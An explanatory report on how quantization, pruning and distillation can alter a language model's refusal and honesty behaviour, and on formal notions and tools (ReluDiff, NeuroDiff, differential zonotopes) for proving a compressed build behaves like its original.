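# Verifying that compressed, quantized or distilled models keep their safety-relevant behavior

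## What compression does to a language model

Model compression makes a trained AI model smaller or cheaper to run. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual methods are quantization, pruning and distillation. Quantization stores the model's numbers, called weights, with fewer bits. Pruning removes parts of the network, and distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one. Developers usually run their safety tests before compression, and the public then uses the compressed copy. Verifying that copy means checking whether it still declines harmful requests, gives truthful answers and otherwise behaves as the tested model did. In this report, the *original* is the model as trained and safety-tested, usually with 16 bits per weight, and a *build* is one compressed copy of it, made with a stated method and settings.

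### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical size at 50,000 to 200,000. The model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a few simple functions. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. An 8-billion-parameter model has about eight billion weights.

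After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps that follow: the program converts the logits into probabilities, a decoder picks one token, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next set of logits. The conversion (the "softmax") gives token i the probability

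p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the token's logit and T, the temperature, is a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more lopsided when it is low.

Decoders come in two main kinds. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply as long as the computation is exactly the same. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares to throwing a dart at a stick cut into pieces of different lengths.

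The difference between sampling and greedy decoding matters for compression. Suppose that a reply to a risky request can begin with "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), at a logit of 3.1, or with "Sure", at 3.0, and ignore every other token. At T = 1 the probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%. If compression lowers the first logit by 0.2, the probabilities swap. Under sampling, "Sure" comes up slightly more often than before. Under greedy decoding, the model switches from always opening with "I" to always opening with "Sure". Since each token affects the ones after it, the rest of the reply may change too.

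### Rounding a group of weights

The reason to quantize is memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor held when Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, made the comparison. Four bits per weight cut that to about a quarter. But four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so a quantizer splits the weights into small groups and fits sixteen evenly spaced values to each group. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the rule for one common format, which uses groups of 32:

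restored weight = scale × code + offset,

where the code is a whole number from 0 to 15 and every group has its own scale and offset.

For example, suppose a group has six weights, running from −0.30 to 0.45. The offset is the smallest weight, −0.30. The scale is the range divided by fifteen steps, 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight's code is the weight minus the offset, divided by the scale and rounded to the nearest whole number.

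| Original weight | Before rounding | Code | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 3.8 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.07 | 7.4 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.18 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The build keeps the codes, the scale and the offset, and discards the original weights. The last column shows the rounding error, which is the build's weight minus the original's. Its size is at most half the scale, here 0.025. Measured as the root of the summed squares, the error in this group is about 6% of the size of the weights. It is somewhat larger in real models. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured a median of about 9% across the weight tables of two chat models with three billion parameters each.

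Groups are small because a single large weight makes the grid too coarse for the other weights in its group. If 3.0 replaced 0.45, the scale would grow to 0.22, leaving only three distinct values for the other five weights. But small groups take up more space. With a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights, a "4-bit" build uses 4.5 bits per weight. By Kurt's approximation, each extra bit halves the typical error.

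How much damage a rounding error does depends on the input the layer multiplies it by. When the input is all ones, rounding the six weights moves the sum from 0.31 to 0.30, which hardly matters. With the input (0, 1, −1, −1, 1, 0), every error pushes the sum in the same direction, and it changes sign, from −0.02 to +0.05.

The better quantizers take advantage of this by running a small set of sample texts, the calibration data, through the original model and recording the inputs to each layer. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much as possible of the error in the layer's output on the calibration data. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) finds the few input channels that carry the largest values. Before rounding, it scales up the weights that multiply those channels and scales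 the inputs down to match, which makes the rounding error on those weights relatively smaller. In a 3-bit test on a model with 6.7 billion parameters, doubling the weights for the most active 1% of channels lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts reference text, from 23.5 to 11.9, compared with 10.9 for the original model.

Calibration protects the behaviors that the calibration text exercises. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that quantizers tune on data meant to preserve capability, and that such data contain no signal about bias. By the same reasoning, calibration text without harmful requests provides no signal about refusal. Calibration can also fail. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B failed outright, while an AWQ build with the same number of bits per weight was sound, so the label "4-bit Qwen2.5-3B" does not identify a single model.

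Many people who run models on their own computers download them in GGUF, the format used by the free program llama.cpp. Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation describes it as a single file that holds metadata and the weights, which can be stored in many quantized types. Labels such as Q4_K_M refer to a recipe that stores different parts of the network at different precisions, and the number in the label is only approximate. Ferrara measured two GGUF builds of the model Qwen3.6-27B and found 5.2 bits per weight in the nominal 4-bit build and 2.8 in the nominal 2-bit one.

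Some methods quantize a model's key-value cache rather than its weights. In a language model's attention layers, each position in a text draws on earlier positions. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and the software stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, cite a 175-billion-parameter model that needs 1.2 terabytes of cache to serve 512 requests at once, 3.8 times the size of its weights. Quantizing the cache means rounding the keys and values while the model runs. Liu and colleagues reported little or no loss of accuracy at 2 bits, but *Kitty* (2025) later found that their method substantially harms models that reason at length before answering.

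A weights file does not indicate whether the software that runs it will round the cache. Ferrara notes that the precision of the multiplications may also differ between serving software, even when the files are byte-identical. Identifying a build exactly therefore requires recording these settings along with the file.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers that seem to contribute little. The simplest version sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. In the group above, it would turn 0.02 and 0.07 into 0 and leave the other four unchanged. More careful versions adjust the remaining weights to make up for the loss. GPTQ descends from one such method, Optimal Brain Surgeon. Developers often train a pruned model a little further to recover lost ability.

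Quantization and pruning both start from the original model's weights. An auditor who has both the original and the compressed weights can subtract one from the other to see exactly what changed, though further training makes the difference harder to interpret. Some of the strongest verification methods depend on this subtraction.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs may be the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, or only the text it wrote. The student can have fewer layers, smaller tables of weights and a different vocabulary, and it can start from random weights or from another developer's model. In that case, no weight in the student corresponds to any weight in the teacher, so the two models can't be compared by subtracting one set of weights from the other. They are linked only by the examples on which the student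 trained. If none of those examples shows the teacher refusing a request, any tendency to refuse must come from another source, such as the student's starting weights or other training.

### Refusal, honesty and the judge

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past refusal, for example by framing the request as fiction. Ferrara's benchmark tests refusal with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests presented both plainly and inside jailbreaks, and over-refusal with XSTest, whose safe prompts sound alarming. A tester needs both harmful and safe prompts, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the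 harmful ones alone.

An honest model's statements agree with the information it has, so it does not make up sources or assert things that its other answers contradict. Honesty is harder to test than truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts. Compression can make a model less truthful without making it less honest. For example, a model that gives a wrong date because rounding its weights erased the right one is less accurate, but not less honest. A benchmark that scores answers against a key, such as the widely used TruthfulQA, cannot distinguish this kind of error from dishonesty.

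To decide whether a reply counts as a refusal, most studies use a judge, either a person or (more often) another language model, that reads the request and the reply and assigns a label. They do this because the simpler method, searching for phrases like "I can't", misses replies that open with an apology and then comply. Kaya's model judge labeled replies as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists sorted replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error, the last for gibberish and repetition. Without a category for such output, a model too damaged to write a sentence could be rated safe.

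Kharinaev and colleagues report that their model judge agreed with the linguists 92% of the time. But the linguists called about 80% of replies safe across the four models in that comparison, so a judge that labeled every reply safe would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. Kaya found agreement of 78% to 90%, depending on the model, and the judge tended to undercount harm. For one model, it labeled 21% of replies harmful, while human labels implied a rate of 38%. Many of the disputed replies had hit a length limit just as the model began to comply.

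An error like that can distort the comparison because it isn't always the same for the original and the build. When it is the same, it largely drops out. Ferrara had two model judges look for stereotypes in the same answers from three builds of Qwen3.6-27B. From the least to the most compressed build, the rate nearly doubled by one judge's labels (4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8% of answers) but rose only slightly by the other's (23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6%).

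### The inherited result

According to Ferrara's essay *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), developers usually evaluate a model at full precision, the result is assumed to hold for the compressed build, and people rarely evaluate the model again after compressing it. Volunteers and companies other than the developer often make the compressed build from published weights, and Kaya notes that this takes a single command.

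Quantized models are becoming more common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. In their sample of the most popular models, quantized ones made up 3.8% of downloads in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Three organizations that mainly repackage other developers' models, partly by quantizing them, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. People who use a model over the internet never see its file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could advertise one model and secretly serve a quantized version of it.

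Even basic checks are often missing. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested all 305 eligible builds of code-writing models in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded any test of whether a build worked. Seven builds failed, each solving at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the conversion itself, not file corruption, had made them useless. For one of the models, adding calibration data raised the score at three precision levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

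The seven broken builds were all heavily compressed versions of small models, and most builds in the library worked. Their faults were easy to notice, since anyone who asks such a build for a line of code soon sees that something is wrong. Users get no such sign when a build writes good code but no longer refuses the same requests as the original model.

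## What it can mean for two models to behave the same

A safety result carries over from an original to its build only if the two behave the same, and "the same" has several meanings. The strictest is that both models compute exactly the same numbers. One of the loosest is that the build keeps one important property, such as refusing to help make weapons. Most of the definitions below compare the two models' logits on an input. An input here means a prompt plus any part of the reply the model has already written. Most of the definitions also cover only a stated set of inputs, so two models that meet them may still differ on other inputs.

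### Identical outputs

Two models have identical outputs if they give the same logits, to the last bit, for every input. Quantization and pruning change the weights, so they almost never achieve this. Lossless compression can, because it stores the weights in a shorter code and restores them exactly before use.

The code saves space that BF16, the usual 16-bit format for weights, wastes. A BF16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size) and seven for the mantissa (its digits). Most trained weights are of similar size, so a few exponents are very common. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and that an exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information. Their format, DFloat11, gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. For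 example, if half the weights had one exponent, a quarter had a second, an eighth had a third and an eighth had a fourth, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 would take 1.75 bits on average instead of eight.

DFloat11 leaves the sign and mantissa unchanged and uses about 11 bits per weight. It shrinks the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from 812 to 551 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors. While the model runs, the software restores one block of layers at a time, does the usual multiplications and discards the restored copy. Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs match the original's bit for bit, so a build like this needs no new safety test.

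But the savings from lossless compression are small. Signs and mantissas are close to random, so lossless coding of BF16 weights can't go much below 10.6 bits per weight, while a typical 4-bit build uses about 4.5. Restoring the weights also takes time, though newer systems have mostly solved that problem. *ZipServ* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed 3-bit codes for the seven most common exponents, which cover over 95% of weights. Its models are up to 30% smaller and run on average 1.22 times as fast as under vLLM, a widely used serving program. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, compresses only some of the layers' weights and saves about 20%.

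Lossless coding also works on weights that already have fewer bits. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) applies it to 8-bit floating-point weights, and Schätzle and Püschel (2026), in *MINE*, apply it to builds quantized to as few as 2 bits. The coding is then lossless relative to the quantized build, which still differs from the original by its rounding error.

### Why the same weights can give different outputs

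Restoring the weights exactly doesn't guarantee the same logits, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A layer of a language model adds up thousands of products to produce each output number. The order of these additions depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out the multiplication on the graphics processor, and fast kernels split up the work differently depending on the amount of work.

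A shared server handles requests in batches. The batch size changes with the load from other users, and the order of addition changes with the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows the effect on a model's replies. The model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding, which in theory always produces the same text. It gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, but those kernels are slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

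Hardware and number formats have similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy replies to math problems across batch sizes and graphics processors. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, replies differed on over 90% of the problems with BF16 arithmetic, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the hardware fixed and switched between BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format with more mantissa bits. The switch changed 49% to 100% of greedy replies, depending on the model and task.

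Fixing the order of addition makes a program repeatable. But Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that two repeatable kernels for the same multiplication can still give different results. They built a checker that compares two compiled kernels and never declares them bit-for-bit equal when they aren't. Another solution, which *CertiSum* (2026) uses for training, is to round only after adding all the numbers, so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

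A lossless build can still produce different logits if its kernel does the arithmetic differently. DFloat11 passes its restored weights to the standard multiplication kernel. *ZipServ* and *MINE* get much of their speed from their own kernels, which restore the weights during the multiplication. The *MINE* kernel sums as many as 64 products in 16-bit precision before adding the result to a 32-bit total, and for quantized builds it uses FP16 for the layer inputs where vLLM uses BF16. Although its weights are exact, its logits probably differ from vLLM's in the last digits.

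On an ordinary server, two runs of the original model on the same input don't produce identical outputs, so a claim of identical outputs has to specify the software, the hardware and how the server forms batches, as well as the weights. Anyone comparing a compressed, quantized or distilled model with the original should first measure how much two runs of the original differ.

### Close logits and equal first choices

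Two models are ε-equivalent, which allows small differences, if no logit differs between them by more than ε for any input in a given set. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this definition to other ways of measuring the distance between outputs. Top-1 equivalence requires both models to rank the same output first for every input in the set, however much their logits differ.

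Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, call top-1 equivalence the more relaxed of the two, and the better fit for networks that choose among options. It is more relaxed in that the logits may move a long way as long as the winner stays the same. But ε-equivalence does not imply it. Suppose that a model's reply hangs on one token, "refuse" or "comply":

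| | Refuse | Comply | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.10 | 2.00 | Refuse |
| Build | 2.04 | 2.06 | Comply |

Each logit has moved by 0.06, so the two models are ε-equivalent on this input with ε = 0.06, but the answer under greedy decoding has still flipped. Since each logit can move by at most ε, the gap between the first choice and any rival can shrink by at most 2ε. A gap above 2ε would rule out a flip, but the original gap here was 0.10 and 2ε is 0.12.

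Whether a given ε is small enough therefore depends on the gap between the top two logits. In one test, Du and colleagues measured this gap at the first token where the BF16 and FP16 replies differed. The median was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the top two logits were exactly tied. In replies that stayed the same, the median gap at comparable points was about 5.9. The rounding noise was about the same in both groups, so near-ties determined which replies changed.

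A third notion, δ-top-1 equivalence, requires the two models to have the same first choice only where the original gives that choice a probability of at least δ. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proposed a confidence-based requirement, partly because a verifier can prove it over much larger regions of inputs. In the example above, the original refuses with a probability of 52.5%, so with δ = 0.9 the flip doesn't count. Ignoring such flips is reasonable for an image classifier, but it is a weakness when checking refusal, because a partly successful jailbreak may lower the original's probability of refusing below δ, and the definition then excludes that input.

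### Most inputs and whole replies

All three notions fail if a single input in the set breaks the rule. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this too strict for practical use, because it rejects a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs as well as one that deviates on 10%. They instead require the two models' outputs to stay within ε of each other on at least a fraction γ of the input set, measured by volume.

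Measuring the fraction by volume makes sense for a network that reads a few sensor values. Prompts have no natural volume, so for a language model the fraction has to be taken over a collection of prompts, such as a sample from real use. The choice of collection matters a great deal, because people who write jailbreaks look for the rare prompts on which a build fails. A build could agree with its original on 99.9% of everyday prompts and on no jailbreaks.

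How often two models agree also depends on whether the comparison is between single tokens or whole replies. If two models given the same preceding text choose the same next token 99.9% of the time, and disagreements are independent, the chance that a 500-token reply is identical is 0.999^500, or about 61%. For 99% of such replies to match, the models could disagree on only about one token in 50,000.

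Real disagreements cluster at near-ties instead of occurring independently, so a reply with no near-ties is less likely to diverge than the formula suggests, and a reply with many is more likely to. Some disagreements also don't matter. When Du and colleagues had one model write code in both formats, only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% got the same result when run. Refusals are probably similar, since "I can't" and "I cannot" are different tokens but express the same decision. If the first ten tokens settle whether a model refuses, those ten match in 99% of replies under the same independence assumption.

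### Close distributions and unchanged rates

A model that samples its tokens has no single reply to a prompt, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let p_i be the probability that the original gives to outcome i, and q_i the build's. Two measures are common:

total variation = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

KL divergence = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outcomes. If the outcomes are whole replies to a prompt, the refusals are one such set, so a total variation of 0.03 means the two models' chances of refusing differ by at most three percentage points. KL divergence is harder to interpret, but the divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each token.

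In the flipped example, the probability of refusal falls from 52.5% to 49.5%. The greedy answer is no longer a refusal, although the total variation distance is only 0.03 and the KL divergence is 0.0018.

Small differences at each token can still build up over a long reply. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0018 at every token, it is at most 0.9 over a 500-token reply. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), or 0.67 in this case, which is too weak a bound to guarantee much. For the first ten tokens, the bound is 0.095, so it can still be useful for checking how a reply opens.

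Neither measure is sensitive to rare events. Suppose the original begins its reply to some dangerous request with "Sure" one time in a billion, and the build does so one time in a thousand. Total variation and KL divergence are both about 0.001. But someone who sends the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one such opening from the build, compared with one in a million from the original. ε-equivalence would detect the change, because the gap between the logits for "Sure" and the usual opening has to shrink by 13.8, which requires an ε of at least 6.9.

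Most safety reports use a much coarser measure, the rate. A judge labels each model's replies to the same prompts, and the tester compares the share of refusals. The shift is the change in that share from original to build, and the churn is the share of prompts whose label differs, in either direction. Suppose that two models answer 1,000 prompts as follows:

| | Build refuses | Build complies |
|---|---|---|
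| Original refuses | 550 | 50 |
| Original complies | 50 | 350 |

Both models refuse 600 of 1,000 prompts, so the shift in refusal rate is zero. The churn is 10%, because the new model refuses 50 prompts that the original answered and answers 50 that the original refused. If the 50 new refusals are of harmless questions and the 50 new answers are to requests for poisons, the new model is worse on both kinds of prompt, even though its refusal rate is the same.

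Du and colleagues found a similar case when measuring correct answers instead of refusals. On 100 math problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27% right in BF16 and 28% in FP16, both 16-bit formats. It solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so churn was 19% although the shift was one point. For a different model, which solved 66% of the problems, churn was only 2%.

### Which notions imply which

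The table below gives the main relations. The limits for ε assume a temperature of 1.

| If this holds | Does this follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | Every other notion: yes | Nothing has changed |
| ε-equivalence | Top-1 equivalence: no | A gap of 2ε or less can close |
| ε-equivalence | δ-top-1 equivalence: yes, if δ is above 1 / (1 + e^(−2ε)) | A first choice with probability δ leads by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)), which is then more than 2ε |
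| ε-equivalence | Close distributions: yes, for each token | Total variation is at most ε/2 and KL divergence at most ε²/2 |
| Top-1 equivalence | δ-top-1 equivalence: yes, for any δ | It covers the confident inputs along with the rest |
| Top-1 equivalence | Identical greedy replies: yes, if the set includes the partial replies | The same token each time leads to the same next input |
| Top-1 equivalence | Close distributions: no | The winner's probability can change a lot |
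| Close distributions | ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence: no | Rare tokens can move far, and near-ties can flip |
| Total variation of at most t between replies to each prompt | Unchanged rate: yes, to within t | The refusals are one set of replies |
| Same label on a fraction γ of prompts | Unchanged rate: yes, to within 1 − γ | The shift can't exceed the churn |
| Unchanged rate | Same label on each prompt: no | Changes in opposite directions cancel |

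With ε = 0.06, the third row gives δ = 0.53, so an ε-equivalent build keeps the original's first choice whenever the original gives it a probability above 53%. With ε = 1, the threshold rises to 88%.

Top-1 equivalence guarantees the same behavior only under greedy decoding. Suppose the original refuses a request with 99% probability and the build refuses it with 51%. Refusal is the most likely response for both, so they are top-1 equivalent on that input, but under sampling the build complies about half the time.

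### Equivalence and safety

All of these notions compare a build with its original, so a build can satisfy any of them and still be unsafe if the original is unsafe. If a jailbreak gets the original to explain how to make a nerve agent, it will get the same explanation from a build with identical outputs. A build proven equivalent to its original has all of the original's faults, including any that the safety tests missed, so a build that happened to fix one of them could not be proven equivalent.

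The alternative is to preserve one named property. The tester states it exactly, for example "refuses at least 99% of the requests on this list", and requires the build to have it if the original does. Once the original has passed, only the build needs testing. The two models can differ in every other way, so the build might refuse in different words, give different reasons, or be much worse at arithmetic. A build that refused everything would also have the property, so a tester who cares about over-refusal has to add a limit on it as a second property, and add further properties for honesty, bias and anything else that matters.

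Proving equivalence doesn't require anyone to list the properties that should be preserved. If two models' outputs are identical, every property of the replies is preserved, including ones no one has thought to test. Weaker notions of equivalence preserve less, and may not preserve what the original model's safety test measured. For example, if the developer measured refusal with sampled replies, a proof of top-1 equivalence, which covers only the most likely token at each step, does not establish the same result for the modified model.

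## Proving that outputs stay within a fixed distance

To prove that two models are ε-equivalent, a tool has to show that their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in a stated region. Testing can't establish this, because even a small region contains too many inputs to try. For example, if each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit can become up to three gray levels lighter or darker, each of the 784 pixels has seven possible values, which makes 7^784 images, or about 10^662. The tool covers all of these images at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

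The methods below work on small feed-forward networks, which pass an input once through a few layers and produce a handful of scores. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Language models use transformer layers, which contain operations that these methods' rules don't cover.

### Why separate ranges fail

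Suppose the original computes 1.03x, the build computes 1.00x because its weight has been rounded, and x lies between −1 and 1. The original's output then lies between −1.03 and 1.03, and the build's between −1.00 and 1.00. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 2.03, with the original at 1.03 and the build at −1.00. But that combination never occurs, because the original reaches 1.03 only at x = 1, where the build's output is 1.00. Subtracting the formulas before computing the range gives 0.03x, which is at most 0.03 in magnitude, so the separate ranges overstate the largest difference by a factor of almost 70.

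Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) built *ReluDiff*, a tool that proves bounds on the difference between two networks by tracking that difference layer by layer, an approach they call differential verification. To show the weakness of existing tools, they joined two copies of the same network into a larger one that outputs the difference between the copies, which is always zero. They then tested whether two leading single-network verifiers could prove that the output stays near zero. DeepPoly could not prove it in any amount of time, and ReluVal timed out after several hours, while ReluDiff took less than a second.

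### Tracking the difference through a network

ReluDiff requires the two networks to have the same layers and neurons, so that every neuron in the build has a counterpart in the original. For each pair, it computes a range for the original's value, a range for the build's value and a range for the difference. Where it can, it keeps these ranges as formulas in the inputs, such as 0.03x, because formulas can cancel later and plain numbers can't. The difference starts at zero, since both networks receive the same input. At each weight, it changes according to the rule

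new difference = build's weight × old difference + difference in weights × original's value,

where every difference is the original's number minus the build's. The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of rounding this weight. A neuron's total difference is the sum over all its incoming weights.

ReLU is harder because it treats positive and negative numbers differently. Over a given input region, a neuron may be on (its sum is always positive), off (always negative) or undecided (positive for some inputs and negative for others). Pairing a neuron in the original with its counterpart in the build gives nine combinations. In the table, o and b are the neuron's sums before ReLU in the original and the build, and d = o − b.

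| | Build on | Build off | Build undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original on | d | o | Between 0 and d |
| Original off | −b | 0 | −ReLU(b) |
| Original undecided | Between 0 and d | ReLU(o) | Between 0 and d |

When both neurons are on, ReLU leaves the difference between them unchanged. In the three cells marked "between 0 and d", no single linear formula gives the difference, so the tool has to use a bound. The bound holds because ReLU can narrow the gap between two numbers but never widen or reverse it.

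In the example, both neurons are undecided, because x can have either sign. The difference before ReLU is 0.03x, so the difference after ReLU is at most 0.03 in either direction. The neurons' separate ranges after ReLU, 0 to 1.03 and 0 to 1.00, would only limit the difference to between −1.00 and 1.03. The rule printed in *ReluDiff* is looser than the 0.03 bound on one side, where it allows a difference of 1.00. A footnote gives the tighter bound, which Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved when they submitted the paper.

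Suppose the next layer multiplies the result by 2.02 in the original and by 2.00 in the build. The earlier difference, between −0.03 and 0.03, is doubled to between −0.06 and 0.06. The weights differ by 0.02 and the original's value is between 0 and 1.03, which adds between 0 and 0.0206. The final difference therefore lies between −0.06 and 0.0806, which completes the proof if ε is 0.1.

The upper limit is exact, since the networks do differ by 0.0806 at x = 1. The lower limit is loose because of the ReLU bound, and the original's output never actually falls below the build's. This slack doesn't affect soundness, which requires only that the tool never reports a false property as proved. However, it makes the tool fail to prove some true properties, and it grows from layer to layer.

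### When the check fails

If the final range extends beyond ε, the networks may differ by more than ε somewhere, or the bounds may be too loose. ReluDiff first tests a fixed number of actual inputs from the region. If the networks' outputs differ by more than ε on any of them, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, ReluDiff splits the region in two and analyzes each part separately.

Cutting the region helps because a neuron that was undecided over the whole region may be always on or always off in one part of it. In the example, a cut at x = 0 removes all the slack. For negative x, both neurons are off and the difference is zero. For positive x, both are on and the difference is exactly 0.0806x.

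When a network has more than one input, the choice of which input's range to cut affects how tight the bounds are. Paulsen and colleagues give the function ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts its value between 4 and 17. Cutting the range of x₂ narrows this to between 5 and 16, but cutting the range of x₁ doesn't change it, because the neuron that takes x₁ as input is already on across the whole range. ReluDiff therefore estimates how strongly each input affects the difference between the networks, multiplies that by the width of the input's range, and cuts the range of the input with the highest product.

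For ReLU networks, enough cuts make the bounds as accurate as desired, but each round can double the number of parts. Tighter bounds save work mainly by reducing the number of rounds needed. On one set of 42 queries, ReluVal had to check more than 66 million parts, while ReluDiff had to check about 66,000.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had cut from 32 to 16 bits. Forty-five were the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each uses 300 hidden neurons to turn five readings, such as the distance to the other aircraft, into scores for five maneuvers. Three others classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and one recognized human activities from a phone's motion sensors. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 queries, and no other tool proved more than 413. On the largest digit network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only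 22 of 100 queries within 30 minutes each when every pixel could change by up to three gray levels.

ReluDiff's proofs cover less than the full definition of ε-equivalence because they bound the difference in only one chosen output. Paulsen and colleagues designed the method for control systems with few inputs, and they leave open whether splitting input ranges works well elsewhere. For a 784-pixel image, halving each pixel's range once would produce 2^784 parts.

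### Tighter bounds on ReLU

ReluDiff loses most of its accuracy at undecided neurons, where it often replaces a formula with two fixed numbers. After the ReLU in the example, it records only that the difference is between −0.03 and 0.03, not how the difference depends on x. If a later layer subtracts another quantity that also depends on x, the two can no longer cancel.

*NEURODIFF* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed limits with limits that vary linearly with x. In the example, its rule places the difference between 0.015x − 0.015 and 0.015x + 0.015. These limits are 0.03 apart at every x, half the 0.06 gap between the fixed limits.

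NeuroDiff also assigns variables to some of the uncertain differences inside the network. Suppose a hidden difference between −0.03 and 0.03 feeds two neurons in the next layer, and the output subtracts one neuron from the other. If the tool tracks only the range, it counts the uncertainty twice and gets ±0.06, but if it assigns the difference a variable h, it computes h − h = 0. Each extra variable enlarges the tables that the tool multiplies, and assigning one to a difference in a later layer removes the earlier variables from that difference's formula. NeuroDiff therefore limits the number of variables and assigns them in the earliest layers first, since errors there have the most layers in which to grow.

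Paulsen, Wang and colleagues show the combined effect on a toy network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, whose weights they round to whole numbers. Analyzing the original and rounded networks separately gives a range for the final difference that is 43 wide. ReluDiff's rules reduce the width to 5.7, tilted limits to 3.4, and tilted limits with named differences to 2.8.

The gains on real networks were large enough to prove stricter values of ε. ACAS Xu scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, so the ε of 0.05 used in the earlier tests lets a score move by up to 5% of that range. When Paulsen, Wang and colleagues lowered ε to 0.01, NeuroDiff proved one property for 41 of 45 networks, compared with 15 for an improved version of ReluDiff. On the largest digit network, NeuroDiff handled changes of up to six gray levels per pixel, while the improved ReluDiff began to fail at four.

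### Differential zonotopes

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues applied the idea to zonotopes, which describe ranges of values while tracking how the values depend on one another. A zonotope writes each value as a center plus multiples of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1. For instance, an input between 4 and 6 becomes 5 + e₁. Multiplying by weights and adding preserve this form exactly, but an undecided ReLU does not, so the tool approximates it with a linear formula and adds a new symbol to cover the error.

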